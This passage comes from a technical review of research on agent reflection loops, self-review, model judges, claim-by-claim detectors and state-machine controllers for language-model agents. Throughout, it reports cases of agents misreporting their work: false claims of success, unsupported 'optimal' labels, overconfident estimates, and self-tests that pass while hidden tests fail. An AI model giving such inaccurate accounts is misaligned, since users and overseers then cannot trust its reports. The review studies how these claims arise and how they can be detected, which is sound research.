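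Verma's explanation is anchoring, meaning that a model shown its failed program tends to edit it instead of looking for another approach. Between 33% and 68% of retries that included the failed program produced a nearly identical one, compared with 2% to 14% of plain retries. Anchoring does less harm when the first attempt is nearly right, so the harm should shrink as models improve. It did shrink with stronger models across the six configurations Verma tested, though all were far weaker than current coding agents.

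Whether retries with test output appear to help depends on the baseline. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they scored 12.2 points higher than a single attempt but lower than plain retries.

In Verma's experiment, the tests that scored the programs also determined when the retries stopped. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) withheld the correct answers and compared methods on mathematics problems using equal numbers of tokens. The baseline was to solve each problem several times and take the most common answer. Self-Refine scored 3.6 to 6.3 points below this baseline, and a version of Reflexion that always retried scored 4.2 to 10.1 points below. The models were again small, and taking the most common answer works for a numerical answer but not for a change to a large program.

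Mirzaei had to force the retries because the published method never triggered reflection on the smallest model. That model marked all 300 of its answers correct, although 40% were wrong, so to an outside observer the loop would have looked like an agent that gets everything right the first time.

The results are more favourable on tasks with many steps. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave three models six attempts at small browser tasks (MiniWoB) and purchases in a simulated online shop (WebShop). Both methods started from the same failed first attempt. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

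| Model | MiniWoB, plain retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, plain retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39 | 55 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50 | 46 |

Reflexion did better with two models and worse with the third. The 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano is notable because Shinn and colleagues had abandoned their own WebShop test after four attempts without improvement. Despite the average gain, Reflexion did worse on some individual tasks. In one purchase, an agent with a written account of its failure failed all six attempts, while the agent without one tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt.

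Bai and colleagues also reran two of the original Reflexion benchmarks with GPT-4o mini, varying how often the agent saw its own reflections. On the household tasks, it solved 76.1% when it always saw them, 74.6% when it never did, and 81.3% when the harness withheld them a quarter of the time. Although the totals for always and never were similar, in each condition the agent solved at least 13 tasks that it missed in the other. An agent may therefore do best if it uses its reflections on most attempts and retries without them on some. Bai and colleagues used this idea to build a scheduler, in which a model divides the remaining attempts among several possible explanations of the failure. The scheduler beat plain retries in all six settings, although for GLM-4.7-FlashX the gains could be due to chance.

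Some apparent learning from failure may come from better instructions. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested small models that write programs for robots. Feedback built from templates recovered 85.3% of 252 failed tasks within five retries, compared with 68.3% for plain retries. But a fixed prompt that gave guidance from the first attempt reached about the same overall success with fewer tokens.

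### Current coding agents

*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye et al., 2026) compared reflection with fresh attempts for 12 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, running in tools such as Codex and Claude Code. The agents wrote programs for 81 planning problems, such as scheduling shifts or cutting stock material with little waste. A program had to run within a minute, use a prescribed method and come within 1% of the best known result. A separate GPT-6 Astra call checked the code for the prescribed method.

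Of 972 first attempts, 853 succeeded and needed no retry. The other 119 were retried in two ways. In one, the model started again from the original task. In the other, the model first diagnosed the failure, then received its own advice and the old program for the next attempt. One retry fixed 94 of the failures with reflection and 67 without it. After up to nine retries, the totals were 117 with reflection and 110 without, so reflection mostly reduced the number of attempts needed.

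Reflection helped most when the feedback identified the defect. After the judge rejected a program's method and explained why, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the agent learned only that its result was not good enough, reflection fixed 25 of 64 cases. Most of GPT-6 Luna's failures were of this second kind, and within three attempts it solved 75 problems with reflection and 76 with fresh starts.

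One model, Claude Sonnet 5, often wrote programs that labelled their result "optimal" without proving that no better one existed, and this accounts for much of reflection's early lead. If these unsupported labels count as acceptable, the lead after one retry shrinks from 27 problems to 8.

For the question of false claims, though, this habit is the most interesting part of the experiment. In one stock-cutting problem, Sonnet 5's first program found a plan that used 87 pieces of stock and labeled it optimal. The label was correct but unverified, because the program had only shown that the plan was the best combination of the cutting patterns it had tried. Sonnet 5 repeated the unsupported label in all ten attempts without reflection. When it reflected, its second program also returned 87 pieces but labeled the plan optimal only after checking a bound that proved it.

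Reflection corrected the claim here but did not change the result. The judge had already found and described the problem, so the case does not show that Sonnet 5 would have noticed it alone. The judge was also checking a rule that the researchers had written into the task, and outside such a benchmark, someone would have to think of that rule first.

Test results may also help current agents less than the design of these loops suggests. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which restricting commercial coding agents' ability to run tests changed the share of problems they solved by 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Even if agents solve about as many problems without running tests, they have less evidence for their claims of success.

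### How the loop fails, and what it costs

A loop can fail because the lesson is wrong. *BenchTrace* (2026) divides reflection into noticing that something failed, finding the step where it went wrong, and explaining why. Agents were more likely to avoid the failure later only if they got all three right. Finding the right step but explaining it wrongly was associated with worse results, perhaps because the agent then focused on the right place but followed bad advice.

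Agents also write lessons about things that did not happen. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* describes work by Dixit and colleagues on household tasks where an agent had stalled. The agent never mentioned the correct target object in its own diagnoses. When a program extracted the signs of failure from the record instead, mentions of the correct object rose to 86%. A false lesson is especially harmful in this design because the harness feeds it into every attempt for as long as it stays in memory.

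Another common failure is repeating the first plan. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) counted how often agents got stuck repeating one action or alternating between two. For one model, one form of reflection increased repetition in five of eight settings, while another form reduced it. Less repetition did not always mean more success, since an agent can try many different wrong actions.

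Reflection can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. An older OpenAI model solved 84.0% of one set of arithmetic word problems before Gou and colleagues applied CRITIC and 80.7% afterwards, even though it could run its programs. It must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. When the researchers let it revise only the wrong answers, it reached 91.0%. In a case study with ChatGPT, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that reflection was more often harmful when the model's first answers were already reliable, and more useful on difficult questions. If this holds for newer models, a loop that reflects on every answer will do the most harm on tasks the model already handles reliably.

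The extra model calls also cost money and take time. In DecompGym, reflection increased token use for nine of the eleven models with comparable figures. Sonnet 5 used 27% more tokens but finished 11% sooner because it needed fewer attempts. *REFLEX* (2026) describes a system that writes control programs for simulated machines and uses about 40% of its model calls for criticism. With 50 calls on a lunar-landing task, it tested an average of 27 programs, compared with 48 for a version without a critic, but still achieved a better final score. With only 20 calls on another task, the two versions solved it equally often, so criticism is worthwhile only if enough attempts remain to use it.

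Most of the benefit comes from the early retries. In Verma's experiment, about half of the possible improvement came within two retries and almost none after the seventh. Wang and colleagues estimate that the first round of reflection in their security module supplies about 90% of the important repair patterns, while later rounds mostly tidy the code.

A loop without a reliable test has no good way to tell when to stop. If the model keeps finding something to criticise, the harness keeps requesting changes until it reaches the round limit. Shinn and colleagues blame this for the poor result on the hard Rust exercises without tests, where the agent kept going and made what they call "harmful edits".

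## Can an agent judge its own finished work?

A reflective retry loop without outside feedback helps only if the model can detect its own errors. A model that can't will accept bad answers and may rewrite good ones. It may also report success because its review found no errors.

### Correcting answers without outside help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often sound relevant, and Huang and colleagues think the request to review pushed the model towards one of them.

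Self-correction improved accuracy in some earlier experiments because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on mathematics rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, since it revised only wrong answers. Without the correct answers, its accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds.

Other gains came from a poor first prompt. When Huang and colleagues reran Self-Refine's sentence-writing task, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. After they moved the guidance from the feedback prompt into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

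Newer models do better. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them and found that unaided self-correction raised average scores on every benchmark. The gains were largest on satisfiability problems, where the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula holds. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check. Self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors on them, and no model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

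On the other reasoning tests, models changed correct answers to wrong ones on up to 13% of questions. On a set of expert multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected its answers to 10.6% of the questions but changed correct answers to wrong ones on 9.3%, a net gain of only 1.3 percentage points. Stav and colleagues compared self-correction with a single answer, not with a fresh second attempt, and they did not test programming. Their results support self-correction mainly where a model can check an answer against explicit conditions.

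### Two ways to score an estimate of success

An agent's report usually depends on the model's judgment of its own work, so that judgment matters as well as the model's revisions. Researchers often ask the model for the probability that it succeeded, and they can score this estimate in two ways.

*Calibration* measures how well the estimates match the actual success rate. If a well-calibrated agent rates many patches (proposed code changes) at 80%, about 80% of them work. *Discrimination* measures how well the estimates separate good work from bad. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

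Suppose two reviewers rate five patches, and only A and B work.

| | A (works) | B (works) | C (fails) | D (fails) | E (fails) | Average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat reviewer** | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.5 |
| **Optimistic reviewer** | 95% | 85% | 90% | 80% | 75% | 85% | 0.83 |

The flat reviewer is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the patches work, but its ratings don't distinguish the working patches from the failing ones. The optimistic reviewer's ratings are 45 points too high on average, but it rates the working patch higher in five of the six pairs of a working and a failing patch. A user who accepted only patches rated above 82% would get both working patches and one failing one.

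To catch false claims of success, a reviewer must be able to tell them from true ones, an ability called discrimination. With calibration alone, users can learn that many claims are false but not which ones to doubt.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. On average, the tasks require changing 107 lines across four files. For each task, one agent wrote a patch, and another agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. The estimating agents could read files but not run code.

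Before the work began, the estimating agent saw only the task and the project. During the work, it saw the trajectory so far. Afterwards, it saw the patch and the changed project. In another version of the final review, Kaddour and colleagues told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patches that worked** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
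| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After finishing the work, all three models overestimated their success by at least 34 percentage points, and their estimates barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. In ordinary final reviews, 72% of the failed patches got a success estimate of 70% or more, so an agent that reported success at that threshold would have made a false claim about those patches.

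Seeing the finished patch did not seem to help the agents predict success. For all three models, AUROC was higher for estimates made before the work than for those made after it, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In one browser dark-mode task, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it didn't know the exact name of a setting. After reading a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a coherent-looking solution distracts the agent from what made the task difficult.

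Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% to 17% between the one-quarter and three-quarter marks, ending below its true success rate. But its confidence fell slightly further on tasks it went on to solve than on those it failed. Gemini's AUROC improved from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work, while GPT's stayed near 0.53. An agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped would abandon many runs that would have succeeded.

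The AUROC figures are imprecise because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. The agents also had to judge the code by reading it, whereas a coding agent can normally run it, so the results are better evidence about a model's opinion of a patch than about a review that includes new tests.

### Asking for bugs instead of approval

Asking the models to look for bugs lowered every model's average estimate by 12 to 15 points and reduced the share of failed patches rated at 70% or more from 72% to 45%. This doesn't by itself show better self-review, because a reviewer can get the same effect by lowering its estimates for all patches, including correct ones.

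With the bug-finding prompt, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for patches that worked and by 12 points for patches that failed, so it became no better at telling them apart. Kaddour and colleagues reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 by rescaling the model's ordinary estimates with a formula fitted to known outcomes. The bug-finding prompt reduced it only to 0.30. Neither adjustment would help a user pick out the bad patches.

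The prompt may have helped the other two models distinguish failed patches from working ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for working ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the evidence for a benefit is still weak.

The prompt helped in one example, where a patch for a library catalogue added a new identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. An ordinary reviewer found the change sensible and rated it at 85%. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, correctly found that another function would leave the identifier out of the output, and rated the patch at 25%. The lower rating was useful because it was based on a specific defect that someone else could check.

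In another bug-finding review, the agent noted only minor concerns and wrongly gave its patch 85%. These reviews also cost $0.52, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.

Kaddour and colleagues checked whether models favour their own work. In a small test of 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets, so favouritism can't explain the main result.

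### Reviewing in the same conversation

Kaddour's final reviewers were separate agents, whereas an agent that checks its own work often does so in the same conversation where it did the work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that this makes models more lenient. They asked models to write patches for real software issues and rate them for correctness. When models rated the patches in a fresh conversation, their ratings separated correct from incorrect patches with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's previous message, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same message.

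The ratings rose mostly for incorrect patches, which are the ones a reviewer needs to catch. Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference, so the patch's position in the conversation seems to matter more than the stated author. Letting the model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias. Reviewing the patch in a fresh conversation is an easy fix, but it takes more compute because the model has to process the material again.

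The fresh-conversation score was 0.99 here but only 0.51 to 0.58 in Kaddour's final reviews. The models and tasks were different, and Khullar's models wrote each patch in one pass without testing it, while Kaddour's agents worked through many steps and could correct problems along the way. An agent that has already fixed every error it can see will leave mostly ones it can't, which would make its finished work much harder to review. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but it is a reason to doubt that 0.99 applies to agents.

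### Knowing that something is wrong

A model may not correct its work even when told that it has failed. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer. Each question had to be clear, have a single correct answer, and not be copied from published versions of a psychological test. Three of the eight models also judged the results. The harness showed each model which questions had failed, prompted it to explain the failures and write advice for itself, and then had it try again.

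The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. When a revised question failed again, it had the same type of fault as before in 85% of cases, though chance alone would have produced about 75% because a few types of fault were so common. Retrying without advice worked about as well as two of the three forms of reflection. The third form, a written explanation of the error, recovered roughly one more question.

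The model o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads. Its reasoning included the rule against copying from the test but falsely stated that the riddle was not in the test. On the second attempt, it defended its choice and submitted the riddle again. So an agent can state the right rule in its self-criticism and still break it.

Reflection worked better when the models could adapt existing trick questions (a final pass rate of 60%) than when they had to invent new ones (28%). The exact rates matter less than the repeated errors, because these models are more than a year old and the judges agreed only moderately with human reviewers. The harness identified the failures, so the experiment didn't test whether the models would have found them on their own.

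### Model judges and simple text classifiers

A separate model can also judge an agent's work. Advani gave a sample of the customer-service runs to five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Advani tried several prompts, including a checklist and an instruction to go through the conversation turn by turn.

No combination separated false successes from true ones with an AUROC above 0.65. Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring 0.640 when Advani removed the agent's closing message and 0.576 when it was included. The judges seemed to treat confident language as evidence of completion, but false claims also contain that language.

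Simple classifiers based on which words and word pairs appeared in the closing message did better, scoring between 0.83 and 0.85 on tasks that were not in their training data. Advani had used phrases in closing messages to label the false successes, but rediscovering those phrases does not seem to be the main reason the classifiers worked. In an easier test, a classifier that saw everything except the closing message scored 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one that saw only that message.

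The classifiers learned how agents tend to write when their claims are false, and did not check whether a refund existed. These writing habits vary between settings. When Advani trained the classifiers on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, AUROC fell to about 0.7.

Two of Advani's other comparisons are weaker than they look. In the first, the classifier caught 72% of false successes when it flagged a tenth of the runs, while the best judge caught 13%. The published precision and recall figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs could catch only 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on this proportion, so the AUROC scores of 0.83 and 0.64 are a better comparison.

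The second is the test on AppWorld, where a classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. Every run in that test had failed, and the score measured how well each method separated false claims of success from honest admissions of failure. A perfect judge would have marked every task incomplete and so scored 0.5. The AppWorld result is therefore poor evidence that judges can't spot false success.

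### Checking each claim against the record

Yang and colleagues got much better results with FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in a coding agent's report and compares each with the record of the preceding work. It then gives a verdict on each claim, with evidence and reasons. Its instructions draw on the types of false and unsupported claims the team had found in earlier reports.

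They tested it on 2,356 human-labelled claims and compared it with a baseline that used the same model and records but was only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad claims found (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

An F1 score combines recall and precision into one number. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for bad claims and good claims, so the more common class doesn't dominate the result. The published figures imply that about 480 of the claims were bad. FaithDetector missed about 60 of them and the baseline missed about 195. A detector that never flagged a claim as bad would have a macro-F1 of about 44%.

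In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls. The saved code used a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, while the baseline found no clear problem in that part of the report.

### Why the two results differ

Advani's judges did little better than guessing (AUROC 0.64), while FaithDetector was right about most claims (macro-F1 93%). The two scores can't be compared directly because they are different measures.

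Newer models probably explain some of this, since GPT-6 Astra is more capable than any of Advani's judges. But even newer models can be unreliable judges of finished work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, whether finished code met its specification. The models were right 53% of the time on average.

Access to records isn't enough either. Advani's judges could read the whole conversation, including tool call results. When Advani also gave Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification, its AUROC rose only from 0.576 to 0.632.

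Checking claim by claim seems to help. FaithDetector beat its baseline by 12.6 points with the same model and records, and the gain was too large to be due to chance. However, FaithDetector also used the list of common errors and had to give a verdict on each claim, and Yang and colleagues did not test these parts separately. The baseline already reached 80%, so the method can't account for the whole gap.

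The most important difference is probably the question each study asked. Yang and colleagues asked whether the record supports a claim, and left out claims that the record could not settle, so the evidence needed for a correct answer was always available. Advani asked whether the task had succeeded, which can depend on facts that the conversation does not make obvious. For example, an airline agent may truthfully report that it changed a booking, and the tool result may confirm it, but the task still fails if the agent made the wrong change. Running FaithDetector on Advani's customer-service runs would directly test this explanation.

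The difference also limits what FaithDetector can do. In the date-parser example, it could confirm that the agent ran three tests and all three passed. It would have to examine the code to discover that the parser accepts 29 February 2025. Similarly, even a perfect check against the builders' records would have missed most of the failures in *AgentSWE*, because few of the reports contradicted those records.

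### What makes a review informative

A model's review of its own work can provide evidence of whether the work succeeded if it checks something that would look different if the work were wrong. For example, the model can substitute its answer into a logical formula, compare a reported file count with a directory listing, or trace a new field through the program to see whether it reaches the output. Asking the model how confident it is adds no such evidence, and asking it to be more critical helps only if it then finds a specific defect.

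An agent's own tests meet this standard only for the errors they cover. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a feature over several stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests. After a failed stage, only 24.5% did. In 239 failed stages, the agent's checks had addressed every listed requirement and passed. More than half of these failures came from faulty logic or a misread specification. An agent that misunderstands a requirement can build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test.

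Repeating the work can also reveal unreliable conclusions that a confidence estimate misses. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, had an agent analyse each of 11 datasets 100 times, with small changes that should not affect the answer. They then shuffled the data to destroy any real relationships and repeated the analyses. An agent that finds the same effect in real and shuffled data has not learned it from the data. For one dataset, the agent leaned towards "yes" on average, but its answers overlapped too much with those it gave for the shuffled data to be trustworthy. The confidence it reported was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were, and even stable conclusions can be wrong.

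Known outcomes can improve a model judge too. *AutoRefine* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a code judge's prompt using the results of past changes. Where tests could establish the right answer, this improved the judge more than adjusting its acceptance threshold did. But these results come from outside the judge, and someone has to keep collecting them as the agent changes.

Even a little outside information can help. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try one repair. The share of chains that ended with all tests passing rose from 51% to 59%. The agents fixed between a tenth and a third of the failures when they got only this message, and between a quarter and a half when the message also named the failing test. But the repairs also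 increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which an agent broke a previously passing test.

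## How does an explicit state controller work?

In a plain loop, the model can skip a review that might have caught a false claim. A state controller can make that review a required stage.

### Finite state machines

A state controller is a kind of finite state machine, a mathematical model that engineers use to design devices such as traffic lights. The machine is always in exactly one of a fixed list of states, and a rule gives the next state for each input. A simple turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a person pushing through locks it again. A push on a locked turnstile leaves it locked.

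A machine has a finite set of states S, a start state s₀, a set of final states F, a set of possible inputs Σ, and a transition rule δ: S × Σ → S. The rule takes the current state and one input and returns the next state. The current state is the machine's only memory, so the turnstile keeps no count of how many people have passed.

Wu and colleagues adapted this model for StateFlow, their state controller for language models. It has six parts.

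| Part | Meaning in StateFlow |
|---|---|
| S, the states | The stages of the task, such as writing a query or handling an error |
| s₀, the start state | The stage in which every run begins |
| F, the final states | The stages that end the run |
| Γ, the messages | All possible prompts, model responses and tool results |
| δ, the transition rule | Chooses the next state from the current state and the history so far |
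| Ω, the output functions | The actions the harness takes in a state, such as adding a prompt, calling the model or running a command |

StateFlow's transition rule, δ: S × Γ\* → S, uses the current state and the list of all messages so far, written Γ\*, to determine the next state. There is no separate stream of inputs. Unlike the turnstile's rule, it could depend on anything earlier in the run, although the rules in the experiments mostly depend on the latest output.

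The algorithm is short:

```
history = [task]
state = start_state
moves = 0
while state is not final:
    for each output function of state:
        add its output to history
    state = next_state(state, history)
    moves = moves + 1
    if moves >= max_moves:
        return state, history
return state, history
```

This algorithm returns both a result and the state in which the run ended, whereas Reflexion's returns only a result. A harness can therefore distinguish a run that reached the end from one that ran out of moves, and report the second as unfinished.

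### The SQL controller

One of StateFlow's test sets has 1,034 questions that the agent must answer by querying a database in SQL. Wu and colleagues designed the controller after reading the worked examples in the ReAct prompt for these questions. In one example, the agent must list the names and grades of some high-school students. It guesses that the table is called "high_schoolers", gets an error, lists the tables, finds "highschooler", looks up its columns and writes a query that works. The controller makes the agent look at the tables first.

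| State | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Init | The harness lists the tables | Observe |
| Observe | The model looks up the columns of a relevant table | Solve |
| Solve | The model writes a query | Verify, if the query runs |
| Verify | The model checks whether the output answers the question | End, if the model submits; Verify again, if it runs a new query |
| Error | The model reads the error message and tries a fix | Verify after a working query; Solve after a table lookup |
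| End | The run stops | None |

If a command returns an error in any of the four middle states, the run moves to Error. The harness applies all these rules by matching text to determine which kind of command the model wrote and whether the database returned an error.

The harness moves from Verify to End when the model writes "submit", so the model decides when the run ends. Its instructions in Verify are to check that the output answers the question exactly, without extra columns, and then to revise the query or submit it. This is self-evaluation, with the weaknesses that Huang and colleagues and others found. If a query runs and returns the right columns but the wrong rows, the model may well approve it, and nothing else in the controller would catch the error. The fixed structure ensures that a verification stage takes place, but the run can still end with an unchecked claim of success.

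In the text-based household game, StateFlow's controller moves to End when the simulator reports that the task is complete, or when the model gives the same response three times in a row. A run counts as a success only if the simulator reports completion, regardless of what the model claims.

### A controller for the date parser

A similar machine for the date parser could look like this:

```
Inspect --> Write --> Test -----> Review --> Done
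                      |  ^          |
         a test fails |  |          | the model finds a fault
                      v  |          |
                      Repair <------+
                        |
                        | five repairs have not been enough
                        v
                     Stopped
```

Suppose the parser again has the slashed-format and leap-year bugs. A failed test sends the run to Repair, the model fixes the slashed format, and all three tests pass. In Review, the model reads its code, finds nothing wrong and approves it. The controller then moves to Done, even though the parser still accepts 29 February 2025.

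The controller did rule out some other false claims. The agent could not have finished without running its tests after the last repair, or while a test was failing. After five unsuccessful repairs, it would have entered the Stopped state, which the harness can report as an honest stop.

Separate final states for success and failure matter because without them, the user can't tell from the last state's name alone whether a run succeeded. In StateFlow's household controller, for example, successful and failed runs both finish in End.

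### The failures it targets

State controllers are meant to help agents that lose track of their progress. *StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers two working hypotheses for why this happens in long runs: the plan gets buried under commands and output, and the agent has to work out its current position from a long log instead of looking it up. The paper does not test them separately.

*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) tests this ability directly. The model receives all the rules of a state machine with arbitrarily named states and actions (one rule might be "From cat, on action red, go to desk") and has to keep track of the state over many turns. The test scores single turns and whole runs separately because small error rates compound. A model that gets 99% of turns right, with independent errors, would get through 100 turns without a mistake only 37% of the time, while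 a few lines of ordinary code would do it every time.

A controller can also require steps that an agent might otherwise skip. In one task that Qin and colleagues describe, the agent has to set up a server that publishes a web page whenever someone uploads a change. GPT-5.5 could configure every part, but it failed all five attempts because it did not reliably test the parts together. It passed all five with a controller that required it to upload a change and fetch the resulting page before finishing.

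Controllers handle errors with a separate state that includes instructions for recovering. They limit loops by counting moves, which stops a loop but doesn't solve the task. Of 21 failed household tasks that Wu and colleagues examined, 15 ended while the agent was still looking for the right object, in some cases because it kept going back and forth between two places. The controller had correctly recorded that the agent was in the search stage, but how well the agent searched still depended on the model.

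The last problem a state controller targets is a context full of old text. ReAct's prompt for the SQL questions has 2,043 tokens, which the harness sends with every call, while StateFlow's longest instruction for a single state has about 400. StateFlow still keeps the full history of commands and results, so it cuts repeated instructions more than old output. *MarkovSim* (2026), a controller for engineering simulations that follows StateFlow's design, goes further by using the recorded stage to manage what goes into the model's context.

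### Who chooses the next state

Transition rules written in code take little compute and are consistent, but they need a signal that code can read, such as an error message or a failed test. Where there is no such signal, designers often use a model to decide the transition. In *SHERPA* (2025), the state machine lists the moves available from the current state and a model picks one. *MetaAgent* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) states the conditions for each move in plain language and uses a "condition verifier" to decide whether the agent's output meets them. The verifier is a model with the same system prompt as the agent it checks, plus the list of conditions. If it decides that the output meets the conditions for the final state, that decision is also a model's claim of success.

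A person can also decide. MarkovSim's planning stage moves on only after an engineer has approved the plan.

*Bellman Language Models* (2026) makes the most use of code. Its controller for telephone support interprets the customer's replies with fixed rules, and when the resulting state determines the next message, it sends that message without calling a language model. It handled one complete conversation without any model calls. If no rule covers a reply, the controller either calls a model or asks what the customer can see on the phone. One step takes about 66 microseconds.

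In *ReFlect*, Huang (2026) tested both approaches on 300 problems in six areas, including mathematics, finance and software. An elaborate controller relied on the model to fill in a record of goals, evidence and conflicts. On 84% of problems the model recorded no evidence, and the controller never reached its closing stage. Different versions of this design scored between 15.0% and 18.7%, compared with 15.0% for asking the model to reason step by step. When Huang used Python code to route the mathematics and finance problems, the score rose to 28.0%.

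The models were Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which are far behind current ones, and a stronger model might fill in the record properly. The code version also dropped the record for the problems it routed, so the gain does not come only from moving the decisions to code. But the result shows that a controller designed to keep a detailed state can leave it almost empty.

### StateFlow's results

Wu and colleagues compared StateFlow with ReAct in 2024, using models that are now obsolete. They also tried a revised ReAct prompt whose examples begin by listing the tables.

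| | ReAct | ReAct, revised prompt | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, GPT-3.5: success | 50.68% | 57.74% | 63.73% |
| SQL, GPT-3.5: cost | $17.73 | $18.05 | $3.82 |
| SQL, GPT-4: success | 60.16% | 57.93% | 69.34% |
| SQL, GPT-4: cost | $147 | $141 | $36 |
| Household tasks, GPT-3.5: success | 55.5% | not tested | 83.3% |
| Household tasks, GPT-3.5: cost | $6.60 | not tested | $2.60 |

With GPT-3.5, adding better examples to the prompt produced about half of the improvement on the SQL questions. With GPT-4, the better examples did not help, and StateFlow beat the revised prompt by a larger margin than it did with GPT-3.5. StateFlow helped most with difficult questions. On the hardest group, GPT-3.5's success rate was 15.7% with ReAct and 36.7% with StateFlow. Splitting the household controller's stages into smaller ones raised its success rate to 88.8% and cut its cost by 15%.

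Most of the saving came from shorter prompts. When Wu and colleagues left each state's instructions in the history instead of removing them, costs rose by 46% with GPT-3.5 and 37% with GPT-4, while the success rate changed by no more than three points.

They also removed one state at a time from the SQL controller, using GPT-3.5.

| Version | Success | Questions lost, out of 1,034 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
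| Full controller | 63.73% | | $3.82 |
| Without Verify | 62.28% | 15 | $3.68 |
| Without Error | 58.80% | 51 | $4.05 |
| Without Observe | 57.83% | 61 | $4.64 |

Removing Verify lowered the success rate the least, and the drop is small enough that it might be chance. Observe and Error give the model new information from the database, such as the columns of a table or the reason a command failed, while in Verify the model mostly rechecks output it already has. Without Verify, the model still had instructions to submit when it was finished, so both versions relied on its own judgment to end the run. The success rates don't show how many wrong answers the model submitted as finished.

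A controller can also be the actor in a reflective retry loop. On the household tasks, adding Reflexion to StateFlow raised success from about 84% to 94.8% over six rounds and total cost from $2.90 to $8.60. ReAct with Reflexion went from 55.2% to 74.6% and cost $27.90. The two designs seem complementary here, since the controller organises each attempt and the reflection carries lessons over to the next. But the agent got feedback from the simulator on which tasks were still unsolved, and there was no comparison with plain retries.

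### Saving the state

Developers now often build controllers with graph-based frameworks such as LangGraph. The developer defines the task as a graph whose nodes are pieces of code or calls to a model and whose edges are the allowed moves between them. LangGraph also saves checkpoints during a run, so an interrupted run can continue from the last one.

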